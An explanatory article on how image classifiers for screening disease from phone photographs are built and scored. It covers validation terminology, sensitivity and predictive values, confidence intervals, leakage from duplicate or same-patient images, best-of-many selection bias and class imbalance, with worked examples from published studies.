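# Medical screening from phone photographs: how far models trained on one camera and one clinic can be trusted elsewhere

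## How a photograph-based screening tool is built and scored

A photograph-based screening tool tests people not known to be ill, and its result decides only who gets a proper examination by a clinician. The tool combines a camera, often the one in a phone, with an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, here "ill" or "healthy". Researchers have built such tools for anaemia, tooth decay, throat infections, skin lesions and diabetic eye damage, often for places where laboratories and specialists are scarce.

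Many of these tools are built from a few hundred or a few thousand photographs taken with one model of phone in one clinic, and their makers report an accuracy between 75 and 90 percent. How well that figure predicts accuracy on new patients depends on how the makers built the tool and what they counted when they scored it.

### From photograph to verdict

*Machine vision model using nail images for non-invasive detection* (Navarro-Cabrera, Valles-Coral and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example from Peru, a tool for detecting iron deficiency anaemia from photographs of fingernails. This anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, and can leave the nail bed pale. Over two weeks, the team photographed the left index fingernail of 909 students aged 18 to 25 on one university campus in Tarapoto, using a single device, a Samsung Galaxy A73. Each student put a finger into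 a polycarbonate box that kept out stray light, and the team operated the camera remotely with a fixed shutter speed and light sensitivity. After data cleaning, 826 records remained.

Each photograph then needs a label from a reference standard, a test more accurate than the one being built. In Tarapoto this was the Rad-67, a meter that estimates haemoglobin without drawing blood. By its readings, 269 of the 826 students were anaemic, 238 of them women. The network could at best learn to agree with the meter, and it was scored as correct when it reproduced the meter's errors. *Development of a Deep Learning Model to Estimate Anemia from Palpebral Conjunctiva* (Nakahara, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) used a more reliable standard. The researchers filmed the lining of the lower eyelid in 225 people in Japan and labelled the videos using a laboratory blood count done within 14 days of filming.

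For some conditions, the only practical standard is the judgment of a panel of experts, who may disagree. In *Feasibility of multi-class dental caries detection using deep learning–based smartphone images* (Kang and Kim, 2026), four dentists labelled phone pictures of teeth from 70 adults. Their agreement was 0.36 in the first round and 0.41 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled disputed teeth by discussion. A tool that scores well against these labels agrees with the panel's final decisions, but it may not detect decay accurately.

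Today the classifier is a neural network, a long series of calculations that uses millions of adjustable values, called weights, to turn the numbers in an image file into a score. During training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs in small batches, measures how far its scores are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. One pass through all the training photographs is called an epoch.

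Eight hundred fingernail photographs are far too few to set millions of weights from scratch, so developers start with a network already trained on everyday pictures. These usually come from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs of subjects such as animals, vehicles and household objects. The network already responds to edges, textures and shapes. The developers replace its last layer, which sorts pictures into everyday categories, with a new one for the medical question. They then continue training the network on the medical photographs, a step called fine-tuning. The Tarapoto team adapted three standard networks for up to 100 epochs each and preferred DenseNet169. They also expanded their 826 photographs to 4,125 by shifting, rotating, zooming and flipping them. The altered copies help a network handle fingers photographed at an angle, but they don't add new students,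 phones or lamps to the data.

With so little material, a network soon starts to memorise its training photographs, which is called overfitting. *Comparing Lightweight Models for Physician-Consensus Pharyngitis Classification from Primary-Care Smartphone Images* (Miski, Ismail and Makki, 2026) describes five small networks fine-tuned on throat photographs from 635 patients in Iran to separate bacterial infections from the rest. In a trial run, several networks reached their lowest loss on held-back patients after a single epoch, and the gap between training and held-back results then widened quickly. The loss on the training photographs alone would not have revealed this. The team cut the size of the training steps to a third before the real run.

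The finished network outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold that separates scores counted as ill from the rest. In *A Reproducible Mobile-Cloud Framework for Preliminary Non-Invasive Anemia Screening*, Huamaní, Montufar-Barrientos and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 0.47 for the eyelid tool they built in Lima.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Held-back photographs serve two purposes, and the terms for them are inconsistent. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes the engineers' definitions from a 1996 work by Ripley. Under these definitions, developers fit the weights on the training set. They use the validation set to tune the classifier by choosing between networks, deciding when to stop training and, often, setting the threshold. They use the test set only to measure a classifier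 that they will not change again.

In medicine, "validation" has long meant roughly what engineers mean by testing, a check of the finished product. The terms vary even in famous papers. Walston and colleagues point out that a much-cited 2016 study of diabetic eye disease in a leading medical journal had a "tuning set" and a "validation set", which a group that later repeated the work renamed "validation set" and "test set". The same confusion arises in applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and asks companies not to use the word for training and tuning. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed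 finishing it among its top priorities for the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

A clinician who reads "validation accuracy: 85 percent" may think this is the result of a test of the finished tool, while the engineer who wrote it may mean accuracy on the photographs used to choose among versions of the tool. The second kind of figure tends to be too high. If a developer saves the network after each of 100 epochs and keeps the version that scored best on a few dozen patients, its higher score is partly due to luck with those patients.

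The fingernail paper leaves unclear whether the model was tested on the same photographs used to choose it. The software kept whichever version had the lowest validation loss, and the paper reports 71.86 percent accuracy in validation and 71.08 percent in a test. It then gives detailed results for 166 photographs, which it describes as the validation set, but for all three networks these results match the test accuracy to the second decimal. Either the results were mislabelled or the two sets were the same photographs. Miski and colleagues kept the sets separate. In each of five rounds, they trained on 431 patients, chose the version and the threshold using another 77, and used the remaining 127 only for the final scoring.

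Even that is an internal test, because all 635 patients came from the same collection. An external test uses images from a source that the developers did not use to train or choose the model.

### Four counts and the measures they give

An invented clinic will do for the arithmetic, here and later. It photographs 240 patients, three times each, with one phone, and a proper test settles who is ill. It trains a network on 192 of them, holds back 48, and keeps the version of the network that does best on those 48. Of the held-back patients 24 are ill and 24 healthy, and each gets one verdict. A table of verdicts against the truth is a confusion matrix:

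| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Healthy | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 23 | 25 | 48 |

Prevalence is the share of the people examined who have the condition, here 24 of 48, or 50 percent. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, 20 of 24, or 83 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, 21 of 24, or 87.5 percent. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 41 of 48, or 85 percent.

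Sensitivity is calculated among people who are ill and specificity among people who are not, but patients don't know which group they belong to. A patient with a positive result wants to know what share of the people flagged by the tool are ill. This is the positive predictive value, 20 / 23, or 87 percent. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are not ill, 21 / 25, or 84 percent. Both values depend heavily on prevalence.

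When a paper prints the raw counts, it is worth recalculating these measures from them. In the fingernail study, DenseNet169 flagged 25 of 61 anaemic students and cleared 93 of 105 healthy ones. Its accuracy is therefore 71 percent, which matches the results section. The abstract's 69.83 percent is a different measure mislabelled as accuracy. The sensitivity is 25 / 61, or 41 percent, but the paper reports a "recall" of 65 percent, and recall is another word for sensitivity. The 65 percent is the average of 41 percent for the anaemic students and 89 percent for the healthy ones. The model missed 36 of the 61 anaemic students, so it fails as a screening tool, and neither the reported accuracy nor the reported recall shows this.

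Changing the threshold changes all these measures except prevalence. If the clinic lowers its threshold so that the tool flags 23 of the 24 ill patients but clears only 15 of the 24 healthy ones, accuracy drops from 85 to 79 percent. The tool may well have become more useful, though, if a missed case does more harm than a needless examination.

Choosing the threshold is therefore as much a medical decision as a technical one. Huamaní and colleagues picked the value with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on their validation data, subject to a minimum sensitivity, and then kept it fixed. On 120 new images, their tool caught 51 of 58 with anaemia and cleared 52 of 62 without, an accuracy of 86 percent. Miski and colleagues required at least 90 percent sensitivity on the validation patients. At the resulting thresholds, their five networks flagged between 65 and 78 percent of all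 patients. Only 19 to 22 percent of the flagged patients had a bacterial label, compared with 16.5 percent of all patients, so a positive result gave a doctor very little information.

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The clinic's 24 ill and 24 healthy patients make 576 such pairs. If the ill person has the higher score in 530 of them, the AUC is 530 / 576, or 0.92. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The throat networks averaged between 0.66 and 0.71. AUC is useful for comparing networks, but it only measures how well they rank patients, and a clinic needs a yes-or-no result for each patient.

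### From the score to the next patient

When a tool scores 85 percent, people unconsciously assume that it will be right about 85 percent of the time in use. That assumption holds only if four other conditions are met.

1. The score is neither luck nor leakage. With 48 patients, two verdicts falling the other way would move the accuracy by four points. Leakage means that information about the test images reached the model during training, for instance through other photographs of the same patient. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *From Retinal Pixels to Patients*, a survey of screening for diabetic eye disease, list this among the reasons why early results were hard to reproduce: some studies had divided their data by image, so that one eye of a patient could land in training and the other in the test. Huamaní and colleagues also divided by image, and say openly that they do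 not claim to have kept participants apart. Their 86 percent needs this premise badly.

2. The mix of ill and healthy stays the same. Half of the clinic's held-back patients were ill. Hardly any population that people would want to screen looks like that, and the 87 percent predictive value will not survive the move to one where illness is rare.

3. The thing scored is the person. A study can count correct photographs, single video frames, or bounding boxes (rectangles that a person or a detection model draws around the part of the image that matters), and get a figure that looks just like an accuracy per patient. Nakahara and colleagues report both kinds for their eyelid tool. Over 1,821 frames it was right 76 percent of the time. Over the 44 videos, one per participant, from which those frames came, it was right 69 percent of the time. Only the lower figure is about people. In the dental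 study, an accuracy of about 94 percent refers to teeth.

4. New images resemble the old ones in camera, light and people. Developers seldom check. Chopra and colleagues found that early competition-style systems for retinal photographs often reported strong validation accuracy and rarely included an external test. They add that high internal accuracy sometimes came from the brand of camera or the illumination and had little to do with disease. In Tarapoto the box, the fixed camera settings and the single phone made the photographs as alike as possible. That makes it easier to train a network on a small set. It also means that no picture from another phone, in daylight, or of anyone over 25 ever entered the training.

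## How much a small validation set can show

Suppose the invented clinic tested its network properly, finalizing it before looking at the 48 held-back patients and using none of their pictures in training. The network got 41 of the 48 right, or 85 percent. Another 48 patients from the same waiting room would probably have given a different figure, because the number of hard cases in so small a group varies by chance.

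A confidence interval measures how far chance of this kind could have moved the figure. If the clinic repeated its study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a share such as accuracy, a reliable method is the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It keeps every possible true accuracy p for which the observed result would be unsurprising, meaning that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of patients. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

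(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the observed share and z is 1.96. For 41 correct results out of 48, the interval runs from 73 to 93 percent. At the lower end, the tool is wrong for more than one patient in four, and at the upper end, for roughly one in fourteen.

Sensitivity is less certain, because it is calculated from only the 24 ill patients. The tool flagged 20 of them, which gives an interval of 64 to 93 percent. The clinic therefore can't tell whether the tool misses one ill person in fifteen or more than one in three. The tool correctly cleared 21 of the 24 patients who weren't ill, which gives an interval of 69 to 96 percent for specificity.

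Many papers use a simpler method, the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors calculated at the observed share. It is unreliable when that share is near 100 percent. If the network had got all 48 patients right, the Wald interval would have zero width, wrongly implying no uncertainty, while Wilson's method would give 93 to 100 percent.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how well methods for calculating confidence intervals work on medical images. For classification, they took 19 trained models on each of 12 tasks and used each model's outputs to build an artificial population in which they knew its true performance. They then drew thousands of samples of 10 or more cases from each population and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. Across their experiments, which also covered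 the outlining of organs and tumours, reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases. Measures that give every disease equal weight required more cases than measures that pool all predictions, because a rare disease may contribute only a handful of images.

Small samples also limit what real studies can show. The eyelid tool from Lima detected anaemia in 51 of the 58 images where it was present, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity is 77 to 94 percent. Even this range assumes that each image shows a different person.

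### Several photographs of one patient

The clinic took three photographs of each patient, so it has 144 held-back photographs. If it scored each photograph separately and the model got 123 right, it would again report 85 percent. Wilson's formula with n = 144 would give an interval of 79 to 90 percent, just over half as wide as the interval for patients.

That narrower interval is false. Three pictures of the same eyelid, taken within a minute, show the same anatomy under the same lamp. If the network gets one wrong, it will probably get the other two wrong as well, so the second and third pictures add little information about how it will do on a new person. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

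design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of photographs per patient and ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdicts on photographs of the same patient. ρ is 0 if being right about one photograph does not change the chance of being right about the others, and 1 if the model is always either right about all three or wrong about all three. Dividing the number of photographs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent photographs. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the 144 photographs provide as much information as about 55 independent ones. The interval widens to 74 to 92 percent, almost as wide as it was for 48 patients.

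Treating images as independent overstates precision, and the error grows quickly when each person supplies many images. Nakahara and colleagues scored their eyelid tool on 1,821 video frames from 44 people. If the frames were independent, an accuracy of 76 percent would have an interval of 74 to 78 percent. Their accuracy per video was 69 percent, with an interval of roughly 54 to 81 percent.

Microscopy is a more extreme case. *MalariaNet* describes a widely used collection of 27,558 blood-cell images that comes from only about 200 patients' slides, or about 138 cells per slide. Even if ρ were as low as 0.05, the design effect would be almost 8, and the whole collection would carry about as much information as 3,500 independent cells.

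Researchers can avoid the error by giving each patient one verdict, or by using a bootstrap that draws whole patients, with all their pictures. A bootstrap builds many imitation test sets by drawing at random, with replacement, from the real one, and calculates an interval from how much the score varies between them. Drawing single pictures instead of whole patients makes that interval too narrow.

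### The best of twenty networks

The clinic kept whichever version of the network did best on the same 48 patients used to score it, which pushes the score upwards. The interval of 73 to 93 percent doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the clinic had scored only one finished network.

If 20 candidate networks each classify 80 percent of all patients correctly and their errors are independent of one another, a typical network will get about 38 of 48 patients right, give or take 3. The highest scorer of the 20 will get 43.2 right on average, or 90 percent, but it is no better than the other 19 and will get about 80 percent right on the next patients.

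This makes the clinic's own result look weaker. A network with a true accuracy of 80 percent has a 23 percent chance of getting 41 or more of 48 patients right. With 20 independent candidates of that accuracy, the chance that at least one scores that high is over 99 percent. If all 20 had a true accuracy of only 75 percent, the chance would still be 72 percent.

Real candidates gain less than this because their errors overlap. Versions of a network saved after the 30th and 31st epochs make nearly the same mistakes, and different architectures tend to misclassify the same blurred pictures. If any two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain halves, from about 10 points to about 5. The gain also shrinks with more patients. On 480 patients, the best of 20 independent candidates would gain a little over 3 points.

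Fitzpatrick17k, a standard benchmark, is a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases, with labels for skin tone. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) examined the code behind the original benchmark results. It found that the developers had picked the best epoch and reported the final accuracy on the same set of images, using "validation" and "testing" interchangeably. Several later papers also used one set for both purposes.

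By contrast, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, label the two kinds of score clearly. They trained a network on smartphone photographs from two Korean emergency departments to tell hives, shingles and cellulitis apart. The version they kept was right on 586 of the 600 images used to choose it, which they call a development-stage estimate. Their main result comes from 100 patients at a third hospital, where the network got 96 right. With 600 images, choosing the best version could inflate its score only slightly. If 20 independent candidates each had a true accuracy of 97 percent, the best would be expected to score only a little over one percentage point higher by chance.

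Keeping a separate test set solves the problem only if developers use it once. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) warn against trying many models on the same test set and reporting the best. Public benchmarks encourage this on a large scale because hundreds of groups test their models on the same images and journals prefer to publish high scores.

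### Test images that the network has already met

Leakage inflates a score more directly. It would happen in the clinic if someone set aside a random fifth of the 720 photographs as the test set. About 138 of those 144 photographs would show a patient who also appears in the training set. A network with millions of weights can memorise the nail shape, freckles or background in a patient's photographs along with the label, so it could score well by recognising patients without having learned any signs of anaemia.

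Splitting a dataset by patient keeps images of the same person from appearing in both the training and validation sets, but many papers don't report whether this was done. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, could confirm a patient-level split in only four of sixteen publications. Sometimes such a split is impossible. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a public set of 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients that has no patient identifiers, so users can't tell which images come from the same person.

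Augmentation, which enlarges a small set by adding altered copies of its photographs, can also leak information from the test set into training. If a developer makes four altered copies of every photograph and splits the set afterwards, almost every test image will have a near-duplicate in the training set. To prevent this, the developer has to split first and alter only the training images. The fingernail study's detailed results cover 166 photographs, about a fifth of the 826 originals, which suggests that the team split the set before augmenting it.

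A collection can also contain duplicates before anyone splits it. Fitzpatrick17k came from two online atlases of skin disease, and Abhishek and colleagues searched it for near-identical images. A program found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. The images in these pairs differed in crop, resolution or lighting, and some were mirror images. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses. If such a pair is a true duplicate, at least one of its labels must be wrong or incomplete.

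A recent audit of brain scans shows how hard such copies are to remove. The images are magnetic resonance (MRI) slices rather than photographs, but the problem arises in the same way. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular set of 7,200 slices on Kaggle, a website for sharing data. The set's curator had said that the current version contained no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images. The researchers' first audit left 832 of the 1,600 test images apparently clean. They then searched for mirrored and rotated copies too, and traced images to an older collection that had patient numbers. This time they found that 1,269 test images, or 79 percent, had a copy in the training part. Of the 917 test images from the older collection, 915 showed a patient who also appeared in training. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had neither a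 copy nor a known patient in the training part. The set also contained 203 files whose names marked them as augmented, 100 in the training part and 103 in the test part.

### What leakage adds to a score

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train the same models on the same data and change only the split, as Duong and colleagues did. Their first split kept together the duplicates found in their first audit. Their second also kept together all images of each known patient and the copies that the first audit had missed. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower with the second split. A completely random split would probably have inflated the scores more, since even the first split had dealt with the most obvious copies.

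*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* cites a similar comparison on lung scans from 110 patients. Accuracy was 81.3 to 83.1 percent when no patient's slices appeared in both the training and test sets, and higher when they could.

Duplicate images can inflate a skin-lesion classifier's measured accuracy when the same image appears in both the training and test data, a problem called leakage. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) has run a series of public contests in classifying skin lesions, and its yearly collections overlap. Clinicians took the images through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin. *An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) reports that one network's accuracy on the combined 2018 to 2020 data was 97.90 percent with the duplicates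 left in and 94.07 percent after their removal. Leakage may not explain the whole 3.8-point drop, because the cleaning also took 11,542 images out of the training sets, and a network may do worse with less training data.

One correction raised the score instead of lowering it. HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia but only 7,470 different lesions, because clinicians photographed many of them more than once. DermaMNIST, a miniature version that researchers use for quick experiments, was split into training and test parts without accounting for these repeats. Abhishek and colleagues found 641 lesions with pictures in both parts. They moved all pictures of those lesions into training and ran the benchmark again. For one standard network, accuracy on the smallest images rose from 73.5 to 82.5 percent.

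This doesn't show that leakage is harmless, because the correction also gave the network more training images and changed the test set. Most of the lesions left in the test set had been photographed only once, and these may well have been easier to classify. Accuracy was 67.6 percent on 1,511 images from a separate part of the ISIC 2018 contest, but that set differs from HAM10000 in other ways too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of leakage. A fair experiment has to keep the test images fixed, or at least cover the same images under both splits, as the brain-scan study did.

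According to Chopra and colleagues, a famous 2016 retinal screening system reached an AUC of about 0.99, while a group that rebuilt it from public images got between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the labels and how they split the data. Leakage may be one cause of that gap, but different labels and undisclosed rules for excluding images could also explain part of it.

This evidence suggests that training a network on other images of its test patients could realistically inflate its score by 3 to 8 points. The best measurement comes from scans, and the figure for phone photographs could differ. But three photographs of one fingernail from the same sitting are probably at least as alike as neighbouring slices of a brain scan, so there is no reason to expect a smaller effect.

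### "External" images from inside the training set

A test on somebody else's data rules all this out only if those data are separate from the training data. Public collections contain images from one another, and their names don't show the overlap.

The ISIC 2019 training set, for example, has 25,331 images and includes all of HAM10000. ISIC's download page requires users to credit HAM10000 as one of the component collections. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin*, a paper on the 2019 contest, lists HAM10000 and a collection from Barcelona as the sources of the training images. Owkin's *Fed-ISIC 2019* sorts the images by the centre that supplied them, and its four groups labelled HAM hold exactly 10,015 images in total, the same number as HAM10000.

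ISIC 2019 includes the HAM10000 images, so HAM10000 can't serve as an external test for a network trained on ISIC 2019 unless the developers first remove the shared images. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* (Alshmrani, Alotaibi and Alfakeeh, 2026) reports 94.7 percent accuracy on held-back ISIC 2019 images and 96.3 percent on HAM10000, which it describes as external and unseen. The researchers used 80 percent of ISIC 2019 for training and validation. If the split was random, they had already used about 8,000 of the 10,015 HAM10000 images to build the model.

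These researchers split the data before augmentation and altered only the training images, but the leak came through the second dataset. The model's score rose on these supposedly unfamiliar images, which is a warning sign that a reader can spot without knowing the history of the data. A score can rise without a leak if the second set is easier or has fewer categories, and HAM10000 does have seven categories rather than eight. But a new source more often brings new difficulties, so a higher score is a good reason to look for shared images.

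Developers who want to combine public sets need to compare the pictures themselves, because checking file names does not catch every duplicate. Abhishek and colleagues found 18 pairs of images in HAM10000 that show the same lesion under different lesion numbers, and the brain-scan audit found hundreds more copies once it allowed for mirroring and rotation. Even after comparing pictures, developers may miss that two different photographs show the same patient.

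### How many patients a test needs

With leakage and selection out of the way, the size of the test follows from how wide an interval one is willing to accept. To estimate a share p to within plus or minus d, a study needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people. For a share near 85 percent and a margin of 5 points, that comes to 196. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

For a screening tool, the important share is usually sensitivity, which is measured only in ill patients, so all 196 must be ill. To find that many, a study has to examine 392 people if half are ill, as in the invented clinic, or about 3,920 if 5 percent are. The clinic had 24 ill patients, and most single-device datasets are too small to set aside close to 196 for validation. A study that scores each photograph separately must also multiply the number of photographs by the design effect.

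Lee and colleagues report that they made no such calculation before their study. Their 100 external patients gave a usable interval for overall accuracy, 90 to 99 percent. But only 16 of them had cellulitis, and even a perfect score on those 16 would leave an interval starting at about 80 percent.

Official and expert advice concentrates on reporting uncertainty. André and colleagues note that the FDA requires companies seeking approval for an AI-enabled device to give confidence intervals with their performance figures. For retinal screening, Chopra and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, splitting data and scoring results by patient, and testing on at least one external group of patients. Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 125 studies in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* and required patient-level splitting, among other conditions,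 before counting a study as stronger evidence, however high its scores.

Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of the 126 papers on classification, only 13 percent ran a statistical test to check whether chance could explain their method's lead over competing methods. Only 65 percent included a test set, and the median size of those sets was 500 images.

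Five hundred images may be enough for a rough estimate of one model's accuracy, if they come from 500 patients, but they are far too few to support the claims most of these papers made. More than 80 percent presented their own method as the best, and the median lead in accuracy over the runner-up was one percentage point, or five images out of 500. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that in 86 percent of the classification papers there was more than a 5 percent chance that the winner was no better than the runner-up, and in 58 percent the chance was above 30 percent. The researchers had to assume how often two models are right about the same images, because papers rarely report it, but the conclusion held when they varied the assumption. They estimate that a test set would need at least 4,000 images to establish a one-point lead.

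## Unequal numbers of ill and healthy people

Half of the patients in the invented clinic were ill, in both the training and test sets. In a population that a health service wants to screen, one person in fifty may be ill. "Class imbalance", the usual term for unequal numbers, covers three situations. When ill people are rare in the training images, the network may learn to overlook them. When they are rare in the test images, high accuracy can mean very little. When they are rare among the people screened, most of those the tool flags may be healthy, even if its makers carefully balanced the training and test sets.

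### How training favours the common class

*Robust Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Oral Cancer Screening* (Bharadwaj, Shedsale and colleagues, 2026) used about 30,000 photographs of mouths that health workers in India took with various phones between 2011 and 2023. The networks had to identify suspicious images, which showed either cancer or a patch that might become cancerous. The training set had 2,932 suspicious images and 14,812 others, a ratio of roughly one to five.

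Training lowers the average loss over all these images. The usual loss for one image, cross-entropy, is −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that gives every mouth a 0.5 chance of being suspicious has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives every mouth 0.165, the share of suspicious images in the set, the loss falls to 0.45. The network can therefore cut its loss by a third by scoring every mouth low, without using anything in the pictures. It then needs strong visual evidence to score a suspicious image above 0.5, and many early lesions offer only weak evidence.

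Low scores of this kind can be correct. If 30 percent of the mouths that look a certain way are suspicious, 0.3 is the right probability for each of them. The harm comes from using a threshold of 0.5, which classifies them all as not suspicious.

Developers usually change the training instead. Class weights multiply each image's loss by N / (2N_c), where N is the number of training images and N_c is the number in that image's class. For the mouth photographs, the weight is 3.03 for a suspicious image and 0.60 for any other, which gives both classes the same total weight. Showing the rare images more often (oversampling) or discarding some of the common ones (undersampling) has a similar effect.

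Focal loss reduces the loss of easy images, whatever their class. It multiplies each image's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class and γ is usually 2. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 1 percent of its loss, while one with p = 0.5 keeps 25 percent. The many easy healthy images then hardly affect the network's weights. Balanced mix-up blends ordinary training images with images drawn equally from both classes.

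Bharadwaj and colleagues trained six small networks ten times with each remedy. Averaged over the six, the test results were:

| Remedy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 92% | 80% |
| Class weights | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Undersampling | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Oversampling | 75% | 88% | 82% |
| Focal loss | 73% | 91% | 82% |
| Balanced mix-up | 84% | 61% | 73% |

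Class weights cut the share of suspicious images missed from 32 to 19 percent, but raised the share of other images flagged from 8 to 15 percent. The focal loss figures are less reliable than the rest because the paper prints identical results for two networks, probably a copying error. The dataset also had no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may have been in both the training and test sets. This leakage may have inflated all the results, but it doesn't obviously favor one remedy over another.

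Class weights seem mostly to trade specificity for sensitivity, as lowering the threshold does. In theory the two are equivalent. A network that minimises the weighted loss perfectly turns a true probability p into w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)), where w₁ and w₀ are the weights for suspicious and other images. This passes 0.5 when p passes w₀ / (w₀ + w₁), which here is 0.165. Training without weights and flagging every mouth that scores above 0.165 should therefore pick out about the same people. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this option, so we can't tell from their results whether the weights helped the networks recognise lesions or only made them flag more images.

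Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, did separate the two effects, though with tables of clinical measurements instead of images. They retrained models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. The AUC changed by −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. If the ranking of patients doesn't improve, any extra sensitivity comes from flagging more people.

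Researchers who work on images are more optimistic. *DAL* (2026), which proposes a new loss for imbalanced medical images, cites a systematic study in which such losses consistently did better than plain cross-entropy. They may well help neural networks, which have to learn which features to look for as well as how to weight them. But to show this, a study needs to report a higher AUC or compare the methods at equal specificity.

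None of these remedies adds ill people to the data. If only 5 percent of the clinic's 192 training patients had been ill, there would have been about ten of them. Undersampling would keep only ten healthy patients, and oversampling would show the same ten ill people about 18 times as often, making it easy for the model to memorise them. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) reports results for similar imbalance in pictures of plants, insects and animals. When the rare class made up 1 or 5 percent of the training images, oversampling, undersampling and focal loss all scored between 50 and 60 percent on balanced tests, where guessing scores 50.

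*Deep Learning for Wound Tissue Segmentation* (2025) found no significant gain from class weights on photographs of wounds. The best correlation between predicted and true tissue types was 66.4 percent with weights and 66.0 percent without them on one dataset, and 46.1 percent with weights and 46.4 percent without them on another. Some groups have generated artificial pictures of the rare severe stages of diabetic eye disease, and one gained 3 to 5 points of accuracy. Chopra and colleagues warn that such pictures may contain unrealistic artefacts, and think a real solution requires more labelled patients.

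### What accuracy hides, and what its substitutes hide

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each group is. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the relation:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

When few test images show illness, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. In the oral cancer test set, 4,938 of 5,915 images were not suspicious, so a program that labeled every image not suspicious would be 83.5 percent accurate. This is the majority-class baseline, and a reported accuracy means little without it.

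One of the six networks, MobileNetV3-Large, caught 59 percent of the suspicious images and correctly passed 94 percent of the others when trained without a remedy for the imbalance, which works out to an accuracy of 88 percent. With class weights, it caught 77 percent and correctly passed 88 percent, but its accuracy fell to 86 percent. A developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the first version, which missed 41 percent of the suspicious images. In the fingernail study from Peru, labelling everyone healthy would have been 63 percent accurate, only eight points below the network.

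Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is not inflated when most of the people screened are healthy. A model that clears everyone scores 50 percent, whatever the prevalence. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) recommends measures of this type for comparing results across datasets with different prevalences. But balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of flagged people are healthy, because a false alarm rate of 12.5 percent affects it equally in a ward full of patients and in a school where almost every child is well.

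The F1 score does respond to false alarms. It combines sensitivity, or recall, with the positive predictive value, which engineers call precision:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the clinic, F1 is 40 / 47, or 0.85. Healthy people whom the tool correctly clears don't enter the formula, so a large healthy majority can't inflate the score. However, F1 changes with prevalence, so a score from a balanced test set can't be compared with one from a population. It also depends on which class counts as positive. Papers that average the F1 scores for the ill and the healthy, with or without weighting by class size, can hide a poor score for the ill when the score for the healthy is excellent.

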